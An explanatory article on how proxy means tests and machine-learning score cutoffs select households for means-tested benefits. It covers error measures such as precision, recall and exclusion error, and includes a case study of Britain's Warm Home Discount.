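# How cutoffs on machine-learning scores exclude people from means-tested benefits

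## How a score and a cutoff decide who gets a means-tested benefit

A means test checks whether a household's income or assets are low enough for it to receive a benefit. Britain applies one to Universal Credit, its main benefit for people of working age, and the United States applies one to Medicaid and to food assistance. In the simplest version, an official compares what an applicant earns and owns with a limit in the rules. Many governments cannot do this because nobody has recorded what most of their people earn, so they use a statistical model to turn facts about a household, such as the material of its roof or the schooling of its head, into a single number, the score. Households on one side of a cutoff receive the benefit, and the cutoff always excludes some of the people the programme is meant to help. When the score predicts income or consumption from traits that are easy to observe,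 the procedure is called a proxy means test.

### Why governments estimate income instead of checking it

*Proxy Means Tests for Targeting Social Programs* (Grosh and Baker, 1995) explains why income checks are unreliable in poorer countries. Applicants gain by understating their earnings, and officials can catch them only with payrolls, tax returns or social security records, which cover a small part of the population and cover the rich better than the poor. In Kenya, more than 80% of workers are in the informal sector and have no formal tax or employment records, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Income is also a poor guide to living standards where families eat what they grow, own the house they live in, or earn most of their money in one season.

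Grosh and Baker, both economists at the World Bank, also looked at the simplified checks that some countries were using. In Belize, hospital clerks set fees from income bands that nobody had raised since 1967, and put nearly every patient in the same one. In Jamaica, a social worker visited applicants for food stamps and judged, with no form as a guide, whether their homes looked too comfortable for the income they had reported. Jamaica's food stamps delivered 56% of their benefits to the poorest 40% of the population. Sri Lanka's programme, which took applicants at their word, delivered 57%. A lottery would have delivered about 40%, so these checks did some good, though not much. Grosh and Baker reasoned that since social workers were already noting down housing and family size, a formula might make better use of the same facts.

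### From survey to payment

In an invented example, a widow of 50 rents two rooms with her three grandchildren. She finished primary school, has electricity and an indoor tap, and cooks on firewood. The four of them live on about $35 each per month. Her government intends to pay a grant to everyone who lives on less than $40 a month.

The model is built from a survey of other households. The national statistics office interviews a sample, usually between 5,000 and 20,000 households (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023, *Moving targets*), and records each one's consumption in detail. This consumption is the label, the outcome that the model has to predict. Analysts generally prefer it to income because people report their spending more candidly than their earnings and because it varies less over the year. The interview also covers simple traits such as schooling, water supply and the number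 of children. Analysts then fit the model by finding the weights on those traits that bring its predictions as close as possible to the labels.

Nobody measures what the widow consumes, because detailed interviews are too expensive. According to figures collected by Aiken and colleagues, a consumption survey in Kyrgyzstan costs about $49 per household, while the short questionnaire for a proxy means test costs between $2.62 and $12. Enumerators therefore use the short questionnaire to ask every household that might qualify about some 10 to 50 traits, and store the answers in a registry. Several programmes can use the same registry, which saves time and money.

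The model's weights now meet the widow's answers. Grosh, Leite and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank handbook, print a sample set of weights. Suppose that these apply to the natural logarithm of monthly consumption per head, a form that many programmes use, and that the formula starts from an invented constant of 3.40. Primary schooling and firewood add nothing. The rest of the sum is:

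3.40 + (50 × 0.0003 for age) + 0.1178 for electricity + 0.4471 for the indoor tap ≈ 3.98

Undoing the logarithm gives a predicted consumption of about $54 a head, which is above the $40 cutoff, so the widow gets no grant. If she had spent the same amount but drawn her water from a well, the prediction would have been about $34 and she would have qualified. The weight on indoor taps reflects higher average consumption among surveyed households that had them, a pattern to which the widow is an exception. It does not imply that a tap makes anyone richer. Even with the lower score, she would have had to hear of the grant, enrol and collect the money.

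### How proxy means tests spread

Chile began scoring households in 1980, before there was a research literature on the method. Social workers filled in a form, the Ficha CAS, on each household's location, housing, schooling and work, and the resulting points determined who received cash transfers and water and housing subsidies. Grosh and Baker later tested the idea on survey data from Jamaica, Bolivia and Peru to see how many poor people a formula would identify. They derived the weights by ordinary least squares, the standard form of linear regression, which minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors. They acknowledged that this is not the same as minimizing poverty, but used it because it handles many variables at once and policymakers are familiar with it.

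Colombia launched its scoring system, SISBEN, in 1994, and Mexico ran its best-known cash transfer programme on a proxy means test from 1997 to 2019. The method then spread well beyond Latin America, and *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) counts at least fifty low- and middle-income countries that use it. The World Bank had a large part in this spread. The Bretton Woods Project's *Beyond the World Bank* (2024), a critical account, describes how the Bank kept encouraging proxy means tests by promoting social registries, despite warnings that targeting could weaken political support for the programmes. The Bank's own *A New Look at Old Dilemmas* (2022) argues that putting poorer households first can often do more to reduce poverty and inequality.

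Machine learning came later, as an upgrade to this system. In Colombia, the second version of SISBEN used separate linear regressions for urban and rural areas, the third used three regressions, and the fourth uses machine-learning models that differ by department and between urban and rural areas. The change of method has mattered less than one might expect. Grosh and colleagues report a benchmark of 19 algorithms on 17 African survey data sets, in which the best 12 were statistically indistinguishable on a standard measure of prediction error. Every algorithm used the usual survey questions, so the benchmark has little bearing on what new kinds of data might add. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) likewise describes the gains from more flexible methods as often modest and variable from place to place. The other development is the use of new data. *AllotNet* (2026), a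 paper on humanitarian aid, notes that researchers have now compared phone-based scores with a proxy means test at national scale.

Many of the systems that governments and newspapers call "AI" are linear regressions. The model used to set Kenya's health insurance contributions, for example, multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results, as in the widow's case. Aiken and colleagues fairly call the proxy means test "a rudimentary application of machine learning". An applicant can learn almost nothing about a score's accuracy from the label "AI". Accuracy depends mostly on how closely the traits in the registry track what the programme is meant to measure.

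### Counting the errors

To judge such a system, an evaluator needs to know whether each person belongs to the target group and whether the system selected them. The target group is the people whom the programme's rules or stated aim define as its intended recipients. Together, the two answers sort people into four groups. The numbers below restate, for every 1,000 people, the result that Grosh and Baker obtained for Jamaica with their fullest model and a target group of the poorest 30%.

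| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the target group | 177 | 123 | 300 |
| Outside the target group | 92 | 608 | 700 |
| Total | 269 | 731 | 1,000 |

Recall, which economists call coverage, is the share of the target group that the system selects, 177 of 300, or 59%. Exclusion error is the share it misses, 123 of 300, or 41%. Both use the top row of the table, while precision and inclusion error use the first column. Precision is the share of the people selected who belong to the target group, 177 of 269, or 66%. Inclusion error is the share who do not, 92 of 269, or 34%. Grosh and Baker called exclusion error "undercoverage" and inclusion error "leakage".

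Economists and computer scientists often use the term "inclusion error" for different fractions. Grosh and colleagues divide the number of people wrongly selected by everyone selected, as above. Lighthouse Reports, following a usage closer to computer science, divides it by everyone outside the target group, which gives the false positive rate. In the Jamaican table, the inclusion error is 34% by the first definition and 13% (92 of 700) by the second. The gap widens as the target group becomes a smaller share of the population. Below, "inclusion error" means the first fraction and "false positive rate" means the second.

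Exclusion error also depends on who counts as the target group. Brazil's Bolsa Escola, a school grant that ran in the early 2000s, served families with children aged 7 to 14 and an income below a set limit. In a 2004 survey, its exclusion error was 74% when measured against everyone under the national poverty line. When Grosh and colleagues applied the programme's own age and income rules instead, the figure fell to 51%. The 74% shows how much of Brazil's poor population the grant did not reach, including families with no child of the right age. Only the 51%, the share of eligible families that went without the grant, measures how well the selection worked.

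Grosh and Baker argued for keeping the method despite an exclusion error of 41%, a level that critics have treated as a reason to abandon it, because they found the alternative use of a fixed budget worse. They compared two ways of spending J$1 million, about 1% of the sample's total consumption. Equal shares for everyone came to J$73 each and lowered an index that gives most weight to the deepest poverty from 0.047 to 0.043. Giving the same money only to people the model selected came to J$286 each and lowered the index to 0.033. The model missed 123 of every 300 poor people, who got nothing in the second case, so the average gain came partly at their expense. The simulation also favored the model because the weights and the test came from the same survey and it assumed that every payment arrived.

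### Absolute and quota cutoffs

A cutoff can be absolute or set by a quota. An absolute cutoff is a fixed value, such as a poverty line, and everyone whose predicted consumption is below it qualifies, however many people that is. A quota cutoff varies, because officials rank households by score and accept them from the poorest up until the places or the money run out.

Under an absolute cutoff, the size of the programme depends on the model. When Grosh and Baker set the line so that 40% of Jamaicans were truly below it, the model placed only 33% below it. When 10% were truly below the line, the model placed 18% below it. A finance ministry will dislike that uncertainty. Choosing the line is also difficult. Grosh and Baker called their own choice, the 30th percentile, "essentially an arbitrary decision", although it was close to an existing estimate of Jamaica's poverty line.

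A quota fixes the size of the programme but makes eligibility less predictable for applicants, because whether a family qualifies depends on everybody else's score as well as its own. A family can lose its place because other households have become poorer. If a programme has exactly as many places as there are people in the target group, exclusion error and inclusion error are equal, because each person it misses leaves a place that someone outside the group fills. Aiken and colleagues measured errors in this way on surveys from six countries, for a programme aimed at the poorest 30%. With a fresh model and fresh data, both errors averaged 37.1%.

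A biased model affects the two kinds of cutoff differently. If a model overstates every household's consumption by a fifth, many poor households lose the benefit under an absolute cutoff because their predicted consumption is now above the line. Under a quota, the same households still qualify because the ranking doesn't change, though a model that ranks people badly does harm under either kind of cutoff.

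### Three uses of a score

The oldest use of these scores is to choose recipients, but they are also used to set what people pay. Kenya's health insurance charges informal workers 2.75% of their predicted income, so an overestimate raises a household's bill instead of disqualifying it, as it would in a grant programme. The household may still lose its cover because it cannot afford the contribution.

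The third use of a score is to choose whom to investigate. Some benefit agencies score existing claimants for the likelihood of fraud or error and refer those with the highest scores to an investigator. The two-by-two table still applies, with overpaid claimants as the target group, but the people harmed are those the system selects wrongly, rather than those in need whom it fails to select, as in a grant programme. Wrongly selected claimants may face demands for documents or a suspended payment even though they are entitled to the full amount.

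## How the cutoff sets precision and recall

When a programme ranks households by score and stops at a cutoff, the number of places limits how many poor households it can reach, even if the model makes no mistakes. Precision multiplied by the number of places gives the number of poor households selected, and dividing that by the size of the target group gives recall:

recall = precision × (places ÷ size of target group)

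In a hypothetical district of 1,000 households, 300 are poor. A model ranks all 1,000, and the programme fills its places starting with the households ranked poorest.

| Places | Poor households selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 105 | 70% | 35% |
| 300 | 180 | 60% | 60% |
| 500 | 240 | 48% | 80% |

### Ceilings on recall and precision

With 150 places for 300 poor households, recall is half of precision. Even a perfect model would raise precision to 100% but recall only to 50%. Grosh and colleagues give the example of a programme for 20% of a population in which 40% are poor. Its exclusion error is at least 50% because of the programme's size, though readers may blame the selection method.

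In practice, the ceiling on recall can be much lower. Grosh and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which social assistance covered 8% of the population in Ethiopia and 6% in Kenya, while 34% of people in each country were poor. In Tanzania it covered 13%, and 47% of people were poor. If every recipient had been poor, recall would have been about 24% in Ethiopia, 18% in Kenya and 28% in Tanzania. Madagascar had more than 20 poor people for each person served, so its ceiling was below 5%.

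With 300 places, one for each poor household, precision and recall are equal. Evaluators often set the number of places to match the number of poor households. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, studied Novissi, a cash programme in Togo that ranked people by their mobile phone data to reach the poorest 29%. According to *AllotNet*, precision and recall were both 47% in the rural evaluation.

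With 500 places, precision cannot exceed 60%, because only 300 households are poor. Size therefore partly explains low precision in a large programme and low recall in a small one. For comparison, a lottery would have a precision of about 30% at any size, and its recall would equal the share of households with a place, which is 15%, 30% or 50% in the three cases.

*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) ranked small administrative divisions of Sri Lanka using phone and satellite data. A model trained on the other eight provinces and tested on Northern Province found 46% of the poorest quarter of divisions when a quarter could be selected. When three quarters could be selected, it found 97% of the poorest three quarters. These results need to be compared with a random draw, which would have found 25% in the first case and 75%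 in the second.

Under an absolute cutoff, the identity still holds if the number of households selected replaces the number of places. *A Poor Means Test?*, a study of nine African countries, found that standard proxy means tests filter out better-off households but exclude many poor ones. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* reports average errors for a basic test of 37% for inclusion and 72% for exclusion. Precision was therefore about 63% and recall 28%, which implies that the test selected roughly 44 people for every 100 who were poor. This calculation is rough because it uses cross-country averages, but it suggests that much of the exclusion came from selecting too few people.

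### Why added places reach fewer poor households

In the example, 105 of the first 150 households (70%) are poor, as are 75 of the next 150 (50%) and 60 of the 200 after that (30%). The largest programme excludes the remaining 500 households, of which 60 (12%) are poor.

The share of poor households falls because the ranking puts those with the clearest signs of poverty first. Further down, poor households look increasingly like their better-off neighbours. For example, they have a tap, or a household head who finished school. If the share did not fall, the score would be useless for selection. Each block has a lower precision than the average of the blocks before it, so adding it lowers overall precision while recall rises.

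A ministry deciding whether to expand a programme from 300 to 500 places should therefore look at the 30% rather than the 48%. Of the 200 extra grants, 60 would go to poor households and 140 to others. Whether that is a good use of money depends on how bad it is to leave a poor household out.

### Setting the cutoff by the cost of errors

Let L be the cost of a wrong inclusion, M the cost of a wrong exclusion, and p the probability that a household is poor. Selecting the household is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. Leaving it out has an expected cost of p × M. Selection is the better choice when

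(1 − p) × L ≤ p × M, which rearranges to p ≥ L ÷ (L + M).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. The costs don't have to be in money, but they must all be measured against the same baseline.

If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for checking predicted probabilities, gives an example in which wrong inclusions are four times as bad as wrong exclusions, so the cutoff is 80%. A programme against poverty would more plausibly treat leaving out a poor household as four times as bad as including a better-off one, which gives a cutoff of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%.

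If each household's probability in the example equals the share of poor households in its block, a 20% cutoff admits the first three blocks, 500 households in all. If each wrong inclusion counts as 1 and each wrong exclusion as 4, the weighted errors total 825 with 150 places, 600 with 300 places and 500 with 500 places. They would total 700 if every household received the grant.

Most proxy means tests predict a household's consumption, not its probability of being poor, but analysts can convert one into the other. The widow in the earlier example had a predicted consumption of about $54 and needed less than $40 to qualify. If the model's errors in logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.45 (another invented figure), the chance that she really lives on less than $40 is about 26%. She would qualify under the 20% cutoff but not under the 50% one. Programs usually select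 households whose predicted consumption is below the line, which amounts to a cutoff of about 50% if errors are equally likely in both directions. Using that cutoff means counting the exclusion of a poor household as exactly as bad as the inclusion of one that isn't poor, whether or not anybody in the government thinks so.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. A household with a real chance of 25% and a score of 15% would lose a grant that the 20% cutoff was meant to give it.

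A fixed budget overrides the rule. If the district can afford only 300 places, officials cannot lower the cutoff to 20%. They take the 300 households with the highest probabilities, which puts the effective cutoff between 30% and 50%. With 150 places, it is between 50% and 70%, the range a planner would choose who believed a wrong inclusion is at least as bad as a wrong exclusion.

The budget can also change which model is best. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (Shifman Abukasis, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital with 1,000 people waiting for a COVID-19 test, 100 of them infected, where missing an infected person costs $19 and testing a healthy one costs $1. One model picks out 200 people with a high fever, including 80 of the infected, at a total cost of $500. But the hospital has only 100 test kits, and since the model gives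 all 200 people the same probability, the hospital has to draw lots among them. On average it then finds 40 infected people, and the cost rises to $1,200. A second model picks only 80 people, 60 of them infected, at a cost of $780, so it is the better choice with 100 kits, though the first would be better with 200. A benefit agency could likewise end up with the wrong model if it chooses one before it knows how many grants it can pay.

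### Measures that can hide poor recall

The next table gives several common measures for the same district and the same ranking, with a row for a grant to everyone.

| Places | Recall | Accuracy | F1 | F2 | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 35% | 76% | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 60% | 76% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 80% | 68% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 30% | 0.46 | 0.68 | undefined |

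Accuracy is the share of all households that the programme classifies correctly. It is 76% with either 150 or 300 places, although the larger programme reaches 75 more poor households. A programme that selected nobody would be 70% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy of the programme that finds 80% of the poor. This is because most households are not poor, so leaving them out counts as correct, and because accuracy gives the same weight to excluding a poor household as to including one that is not poor. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to check 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers used accuracy to evaluate models that sort cases into two classes. For a fixed quota, Flores and colleagues recommend precision or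 recall at that quota.

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen poor household ranks as needier than a randomly chosen better-off one. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. In the example, AUC is about 0.77 if the order within each block is random. Because AUC describes the whole ranking rather than any particular cutoff, it would be the same whether the programme had 150 places and missed 65% of the poor or had 500 places and missed 20%. AUC is therefore reasonable for comparing models before the number of places is known, but a poor guide to what happens once it is.

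*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, does not generally work better when the target group is small, despite its reputation for doing so. The measure can also favour improvements for groups in which a larger share of people belong to the target group. For a poverty programme, that could mean better predictions in poor regions and continued neglect of poor households in richer ones.

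R-squared depends on errors across the whole range of consumption. A model can have a high R-squared because it separates the rich from the middle, which doesn't affect who gets a grant, and still confuse households near the cutoff. A uniform overstatement of consumption, on the other hand, lowers R-squared but doesn't change who is selected under a quota. The model in the Sri Lankan study fit well overall, with a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual rankings of almost 14,000 divisions. It found 83% of the poorest quarter but only 55% of the poorest 100 divisions. Algama and colleagues also caution that their label was an index of household assets. Only 17 of the 25 larger districts with the most consumption poverty were among the 25 poorest by assets, so even a perfect prediction of the label would have missed some poor areas.

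### F1, F2 and the Matthews coefficient

Some measures combine the two errors into one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. F2 leans towards recall. Written in terms of households, the two are

F1 = 2S ÷ (2S + wrong exclusions + wrong inclusions)

F2 = 5S ÷ (5S + 4 × wrong exclusions + wrong inclusions),

where S is the number of poor households selected. Descriptions of F2 usually say that it gives recall twice the weight, but in the formula a wrong exclusion counts four times as much as a wrong inclusion. Neither measure gives any credit for correctly leaving out a better-off household. The Matthews correlation coefficient does. It is the correlation between being poor and being selected, and it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a selection no better than chance.

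The best size for the programme therefore depends on the measure. The Matthews coefficient is highest with 300 places, F2 is highest with 500, and F1 is the same for both. F2 is also higher for a grant to everyone than for the 300-place programme, so a higher F2 does not always mean more accurate targeting. An agency that picks one of these measures is deciding how much weight to give each of the two errors, and it would do better to make that decision openly.

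The choice of measure changes which algorithm looks best. Grosh and colleagues report an African benchmark that compared 19 algorithms on four measures. One algorithm, a form of quantile regression, did badly on a standard measure of prediction error and on the Matthews coefficient, but was among the best on F2. The type of cutoff also mattered, since the same algorithm was among the best on F1 and F2 with a poverty line but among the worst with a quota.

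A likely explanation is that quantile regression predicts a chosen percentile of consumption instead of the average. Choosing a low percentile lowers every prediction, so more households fall below a fixed line and recall rises. A quota fixes the number of households selected, so lower predictions do not raise recall in this way.

Gradient-boosted quantile trees, which combine many small decision trees, did well with both kinds of cutoff, and so did logistic regression, a much simpler method. An algorithm that classifies each household by its most similar neighbours did badly with both. Most differences between the algorithms were below 5%, so an agency has less to gain from searching for the best algorithm than from deciding which errors it most wants to avoid.

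### The dispute over rationing

People who run or study these programmes disagree about how much effort to put into removing better-off households. Grosh and colleagues argue that it depends on the budget. If the budget is fixed and too small for all the poor, a better-off recipient takes money that could have helped a poor household, so reducing inclusion errors is a way to reduce exclusion errors.

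The arithmetic supports them. When a programme fills all its places,

wrong exclusions = wrong inclusions + (size of target group − places).

If the number of places is fixed, the term in brackets is constant, so wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions rise and fall together. The same model therefore minimises both, however the two errors are weighted. If a better model replaced 30 of the 120 better-off recipients in the 300-place programme with poor households, recall would rise from 60% to 70%.

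This holds only if the money stays in the programme and the improvement comes from a better ranking. If the treasury keeps the savings, no poor household gains. If officials tighten the cutoff from 500 places to 300 to remove better-off recipients, they remove 140 better-off households but also 60 poor ones. Precision rises from 48% to 60%, which a government would call a success if it counted only inclusion errors, but recall falls from 80% to 60%.

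Grosh and colleagues accept that the argument changes when the budget covers all the poor and some people included by mistake. Removing those people then saves money without reaching anyone new. They also see a growing consensus, driven partly by human rights arguments, that exclusion errors deserve more weight. UNICEF raised this concern in the 1980s. Britain let the number of places grow when it removed a cutoff from the Warm Home Discount, a rebate on energy bills.

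However, money spent on more recipients could be used for other things, and with a fixed budget, more recipients means smaller payments (Food Security Portal, 2025). In the example, a monthly budget of $6,000 would pay 150 households $40 each, 300 households $20 each, or 500 households $12 each. Payments can become too small to help much. Grosh and colleagues illustrate this with an economy of ten people, four of whom are below a poverty line of $20, and a budget of $30. Paying everyone $3 lifts nobody over the line. Paying $15 each to the people with incomes of $8 and $11 lifts both over it, but the poorest person, who has $6, gets nothing.

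The case for concentrating on inclusion errors is strongest within a single budget year, when the number of places is fixed. Over a longer period, it is weak in countries such as Kenya, where, on the figures above, even perfect selection would have left out more than 80% of the poor. How much recall a programme gains from extra places, compared with better prediction, has to be measured separately.

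### Households on either side of the line

All the measures above except R-squared classify a household as either in or out of the target group. They give a family just below the poverty line the same weight as a destitute one, and treat a family just above it the same as a rich one. Grosh and colleagues object that a grant is worth almost the same to a household at the 19th percentile of the income distribution as to one at the 21st, even if the line is at the 20th. Confusing these two households is a common error that does little harm, while confusing a household at the 5th percentile with one at the 60th is rarer and much more serious. The error rates give both errors the same weight.

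One remedy is to weight each missed household by how far below the line it is. If the weight is the square of the shortfall, a household $20 below the line counts four times as much as one $10 below. Another remedy is to report the share of households reached at each level of income. Grosh and colleagues do this for a proxy means test designed to cover 17% of a population. The test reached 65% of the poorest tenth and 39% of the next tenth. Many of its mistakes were near the line, where households differ little, but that doesn't excuse missing about a third of the poorest tenth.

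A household predicted to live on $39.90 a month gets the whole grant and one predicted to live on $40.10 gets nothing, although with the error assumed for the widow's score, the first has only a 50.3% chance of really being poorer. The grant can also leave recipients better off than people who had slightly more than them before. In the ten-person economy, the two people who receive $15 go from $8 and $11 to $23 and $26, while a poor neighbour who receives nothing stays at $15.

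## A cutoff in use and its removal: the Warm Home Discount in Britain

The Warm Home Discount takes £150 a year off the energy bills of low-income households in Britain. Energy suppliers give the rebate and recover the cost through a levy on all household gas and electricity bills. Between 2022 and 2025, most working-age households in England and Wales had to receive a means-tested benefit and live in a home that a model predicted was expensive to heat. The government removed the heating-cost condition for the winter of 2025/26, after publishing estimates of precision and recall with and without the model's cutoff.

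The estimates come from *Expanding the Warm Home Discount Scheme 2025/26* (2025), an impact assessment by the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The target group is households in fuel poverty. In England, a household is in fuel poverty if its income after housing and energy costs is below the poverty line and its home is rated below band C for energy efficiency, on a scale from A to G. About 2.7 million English households, or 11%, met that definition in 2024. Officials have no data that identify these households directly.

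### Why the government added a cutoff

When the scheme began in 2011, it gave automatic rebates to pensioners on the Guarantee Credit, a benefit for those with low incomes. Other households had to apply to their supplier, which accepted them in order of application until its money ran out. An evaluation in 2017 found that this was a poor way to reach people in fuel poverty. BEIS's *Warm Home Discount* (2021), the then energy department's case for reform, summarises the findings. Analysts at University College London found that the pensioners' eligibility was a weak guide to whether a home was colder than 18°C, because many of them lived in mid-20th-century social housing flats. The building's energy performance and age were among the better predictors. One weakness of the evaluation is that its figures for the rebate's effects came from theoretical modelling rather than measurements in recipients'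 homes.

The budget was the other reason for a cutoff. BEIS had enough money for about 1.9 million rebates in England and Wales, and estimated that 37% of recipients would be in fuel poverty under the existing rules. Adding a test of heating costs would raise this to 42% on the same budget, increasing the number of fuel-poor households that received the rebate from about 700,000 to 800,000. The government chose a larger version of the scheme, which with another £117 million a year could reach 2.7 million households, 47% of them in fuel poverty.

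In that projection, precision rose as the scheme grew, whereas in the hypothetical district it fell. The difference probably arose because about a million of the places went to pensioners on the Guarantee Credit, who kept their rebate whatever their home was like, while all the extra places went to households that the model had ranked. About 59% of the added recipients were in fuel poverty. An expansion can raise precision if the new places go to a better-targeted part of the programme.

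Some households also lost the rebate under the new rules. The old scheme had given weight to disability benefits, but the reform dropped them as a criterion. BEIS expected the number of recipient households with someone on either of two main disability benefits to fall from 710,000 to 500,000. It argued that many of those losing the rebate had higher incomes, and that about as many disabled households in fuel poverty would receive it as before.

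### A regression on three facts about a building

A linear regression calculated the score from a home's type, age and floor area. The data on each home came from the Valuation Office Agency, which values property for tax, and the regression's weights came from a survey of English housing. In an example from BEIS, a semi-detached house of 90 square metres had a predicted cost of about £1,120 a year if it was built in 1990 and about £1,160 if it was built in 1980.

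The UK government's *Warm Home Discount* (2023) sets out who was eligible in the second winter. The model sorted homes by type (six), age (eight bands) and floor area (eleven bands), giving 528 combinations, and the government published a list of those that passed. Households could look up their result, and those that thought the official record of their home was wrong could phone a helpline and ask for a new score based on other documents. The only machine-learning method of any complexity was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Officials used it to estimate missing floor areas for homes that had an energy certificate. Fewer than 2% of homes were missing their type, age or floor area.

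In the 2021 version of the model, a building's type, age and size explained a little under half of the variation in energy costs (adjusted R-squared of 0.47). Two houses that matched on all three had the same score even if only one had good insulation. The model also did not account for illness or disability, which can force people to heat their homes for longer.

The score also did not quite match the government's definition of fuel poverty. It predicted energy costs, but England had recently switched from a definition based on high energy costs to one based on inefficient homes. Officials kept predicting costs because only 50% to 60% of homes had a certificate with an efficiency rating. Energy costs can be high in a large, efficient house and low in a small, badly insulated flat. BEIS considered the mismatch tolerable because 88% of the households in fuel poverty under the old definition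 were also in fuel poverty under the new one.

### How officials chose the cutoff

The government set the cutoff where it expected the rebates to use up the budget. For the first winter it planned to spend £290 million on the households it selected by score, enough for about 1.9 million rebates. Officials ranked households on benefits by predicted cost, but they had to include more than the first 1.9 million because some of those would never be paid. People whose benefit records don't match a supplier's accounts have to phone the helpline, so officials had to forecast how many would match and how many would call. If they had expected 80% of the households above the cutoff to get a rebate (an invented figure), they would have set the cutoff to include about 2.4 million households.

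The forecast was too high. Fewer people phoned than officials had expected, and fewer of the unmatched households met another condition, being named on an electricity account. The UK government acknowledged that fewer households received the rebate than it had planned for. Some households just below the line had missed out because officials overestimated how many people above it would claim. The government lowered the line for the winter of 2023/24, when it planned to spend £302 million on about 2 million rebates.

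The cutoff was thus a quota when officials first set it. They intended to keep the same score in later years, as an absolute cutoff, so that families would not lose the rebate when their circumstances had not changed. They reserved the right to move it if spending repeatedly missed its target.

Officials chose a second cutoff, an income limit for families on tax credits, by testing which value gave the highest precision. For a couple without children, that value was £23,950. By the model's estimate, 57% of the households selected by score at that limit were in fuel poverty. With a fixed budget, the same limit would also have had the highest recall.

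### The projected effect of removing the cutoff

The next table gives DESNZ's estimates for 2025/26. DESNZ calls precision the "hit rate". The figures for added households follow from the other two columns.

| | With the cutoff | Without it | Added households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebates | 3.4 million | 6.1 million | 2.7 million |
| Recipients in fuel poverty | 1.1 million | 1.6 million | 0.5 million |
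| Precision, fuel poverty | about 35% | about 25% | about 19% |
| Recall, fuel poverty | about 30% | about 45% | – |
| Precision, energy costs above 10% of income | about 55% | about 55% | about 55% |
| Recall, energy costs above 10% of income | about 25% | about 45% | – |

Recall rose because the number of rebates grew by 79% while precision fell by much less. About 500,000 of the 2.7 million added households, or 19%, were in fuel poverty. DESNZ rounded its figures, so the unrounded share in its model could be from about 15% to 22%. In England, 11% of all households and 23% of those on a means-tested benefit are in fuel poverty. The households below the cutoff were therefore somewhat less likely to be in fuel poverty than benefit claimants in general, but more likely than the public as a whole. The score carried some information, but not enough to safely assume that a household below the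 cutoff was not in need.

All these percentages come from modelling. DESNZ applied the rules to households in the 2022/23 English Housing Survey and scaled the results up to Great Britain, although Scotland and Wales define fuel poverty differently. Nobody checked the circumstances of actual recipients. The estimate of 35% for the scheme with its cutoff is well below the 47% that BEIS had projected, but this is not good evidence that the model had failed. The two figures come from surveys five years apart, fuel poverty had fallen in the meantime, and the earlier figure measured fuel poverty before households received the rebate.

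At £150 a rebate, the expansion costs about £800 for each extra household in fuel poverty that it reaches. The same money could have raised the rebate for existing recipients from £150 to about £270. Households in fuel poverty would then have received 35% of the money instead of 19%. The larger rebate would also have helped each of them more, since the average fuel-poor household in England is £407 a year short of what it needs. But about 70% of the fuel-poor population would still have received nothing.

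### A different definition of need

The fall in precision depends on England's definition of fuel poverty, under which a family in a home rated C or better is not in fuel poverty, however poor it is. DESNZ also used a measure closer to the Scottish and Welsh definitions, counting low-income households that would need to spend more than 10% of their income after housing costs to heat their homes properly. By this measure, precision was about 55% both with and without the cutoff, and removing the cutoff raised recall from about 25% to 45%. Around 1.5 million of the 2.7 million added households were in need by this measure, at a cost of about £270 per household in need.

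The likely reason is that the model did not use income. It ranked households by their predicted energy costs, whereas the 10% measure compares those costs with income. A lone parent in a small flat may have lower bills than a couple in a draughty house and still find them harder to pay. The cutoff did improve the selection if the aim is to reach poor people in inefficient homes. But if the aim is to help people who cannot afford their energy, it seems to have saved money by excluding households that needed help as much as those it admitted.

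I would not call either definition the correct one. The English definition suits a programme that insulates homes because it identifies the homes that need the work. It is harder to defend as a way to decide who should get money off a bill.

### The households below the cutoff

The score was lowest for homes that were small, new or attached to their neighbours. DESNZ expected the number of recipients to grow by 150% in London, from 380,000 to 950,000, but by only 50% in the North East and in Wales. London's many flats probably account for much of the difference. Lone parents made up 22% of the newly eligible households but only 7% of households in England, and about a quarter of them were in fuel poverty.

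The cutoff also treated age groups unequally. A pensioner on the Guarantee Credit received the rebate in any home, while a family on Universal Credit in an identical flat might not. Removing the cutoff ended this difference.

Official figures for the first winter without the cutoff, in the UK government's *Warm Home Discount statistics, 2025 to 2026* (2026), are consistent with this. Flats went from having one of the lowest rates of receipt of any type of home to one of the highest, with 25% receiving the rebate compared with 5% of detached houses. Receipt increased most among newer homes, and smaller homes are now more likely to receive the rebate than larger ones.

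Almost half of all households in social housing now get the rebate, and they receive 47% of the money. Receipt is highest in homes built between 1945 and 1964. The 2017 evaluation criticised the original scheme for paying pensioners in social housing flats of about that age. The expansion has therefore brought back some of what the cutoff was meant to correct. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the scheme is for people in cold homes or for people with little money.

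### Why recall stops near 45%

Even without a cutoff, the scheme misses more than half of the households in fuel poverty. DESNZ gives two reasons. Around a million of the 2.7 million fuel-poor households in England are ineligible because they do not claim a means-tested benefit. About 30% of households that do claim one never receive the rebate, either because neither the claimant nor their partner is named on the energy bill or because their benefit record does not match an energy account.

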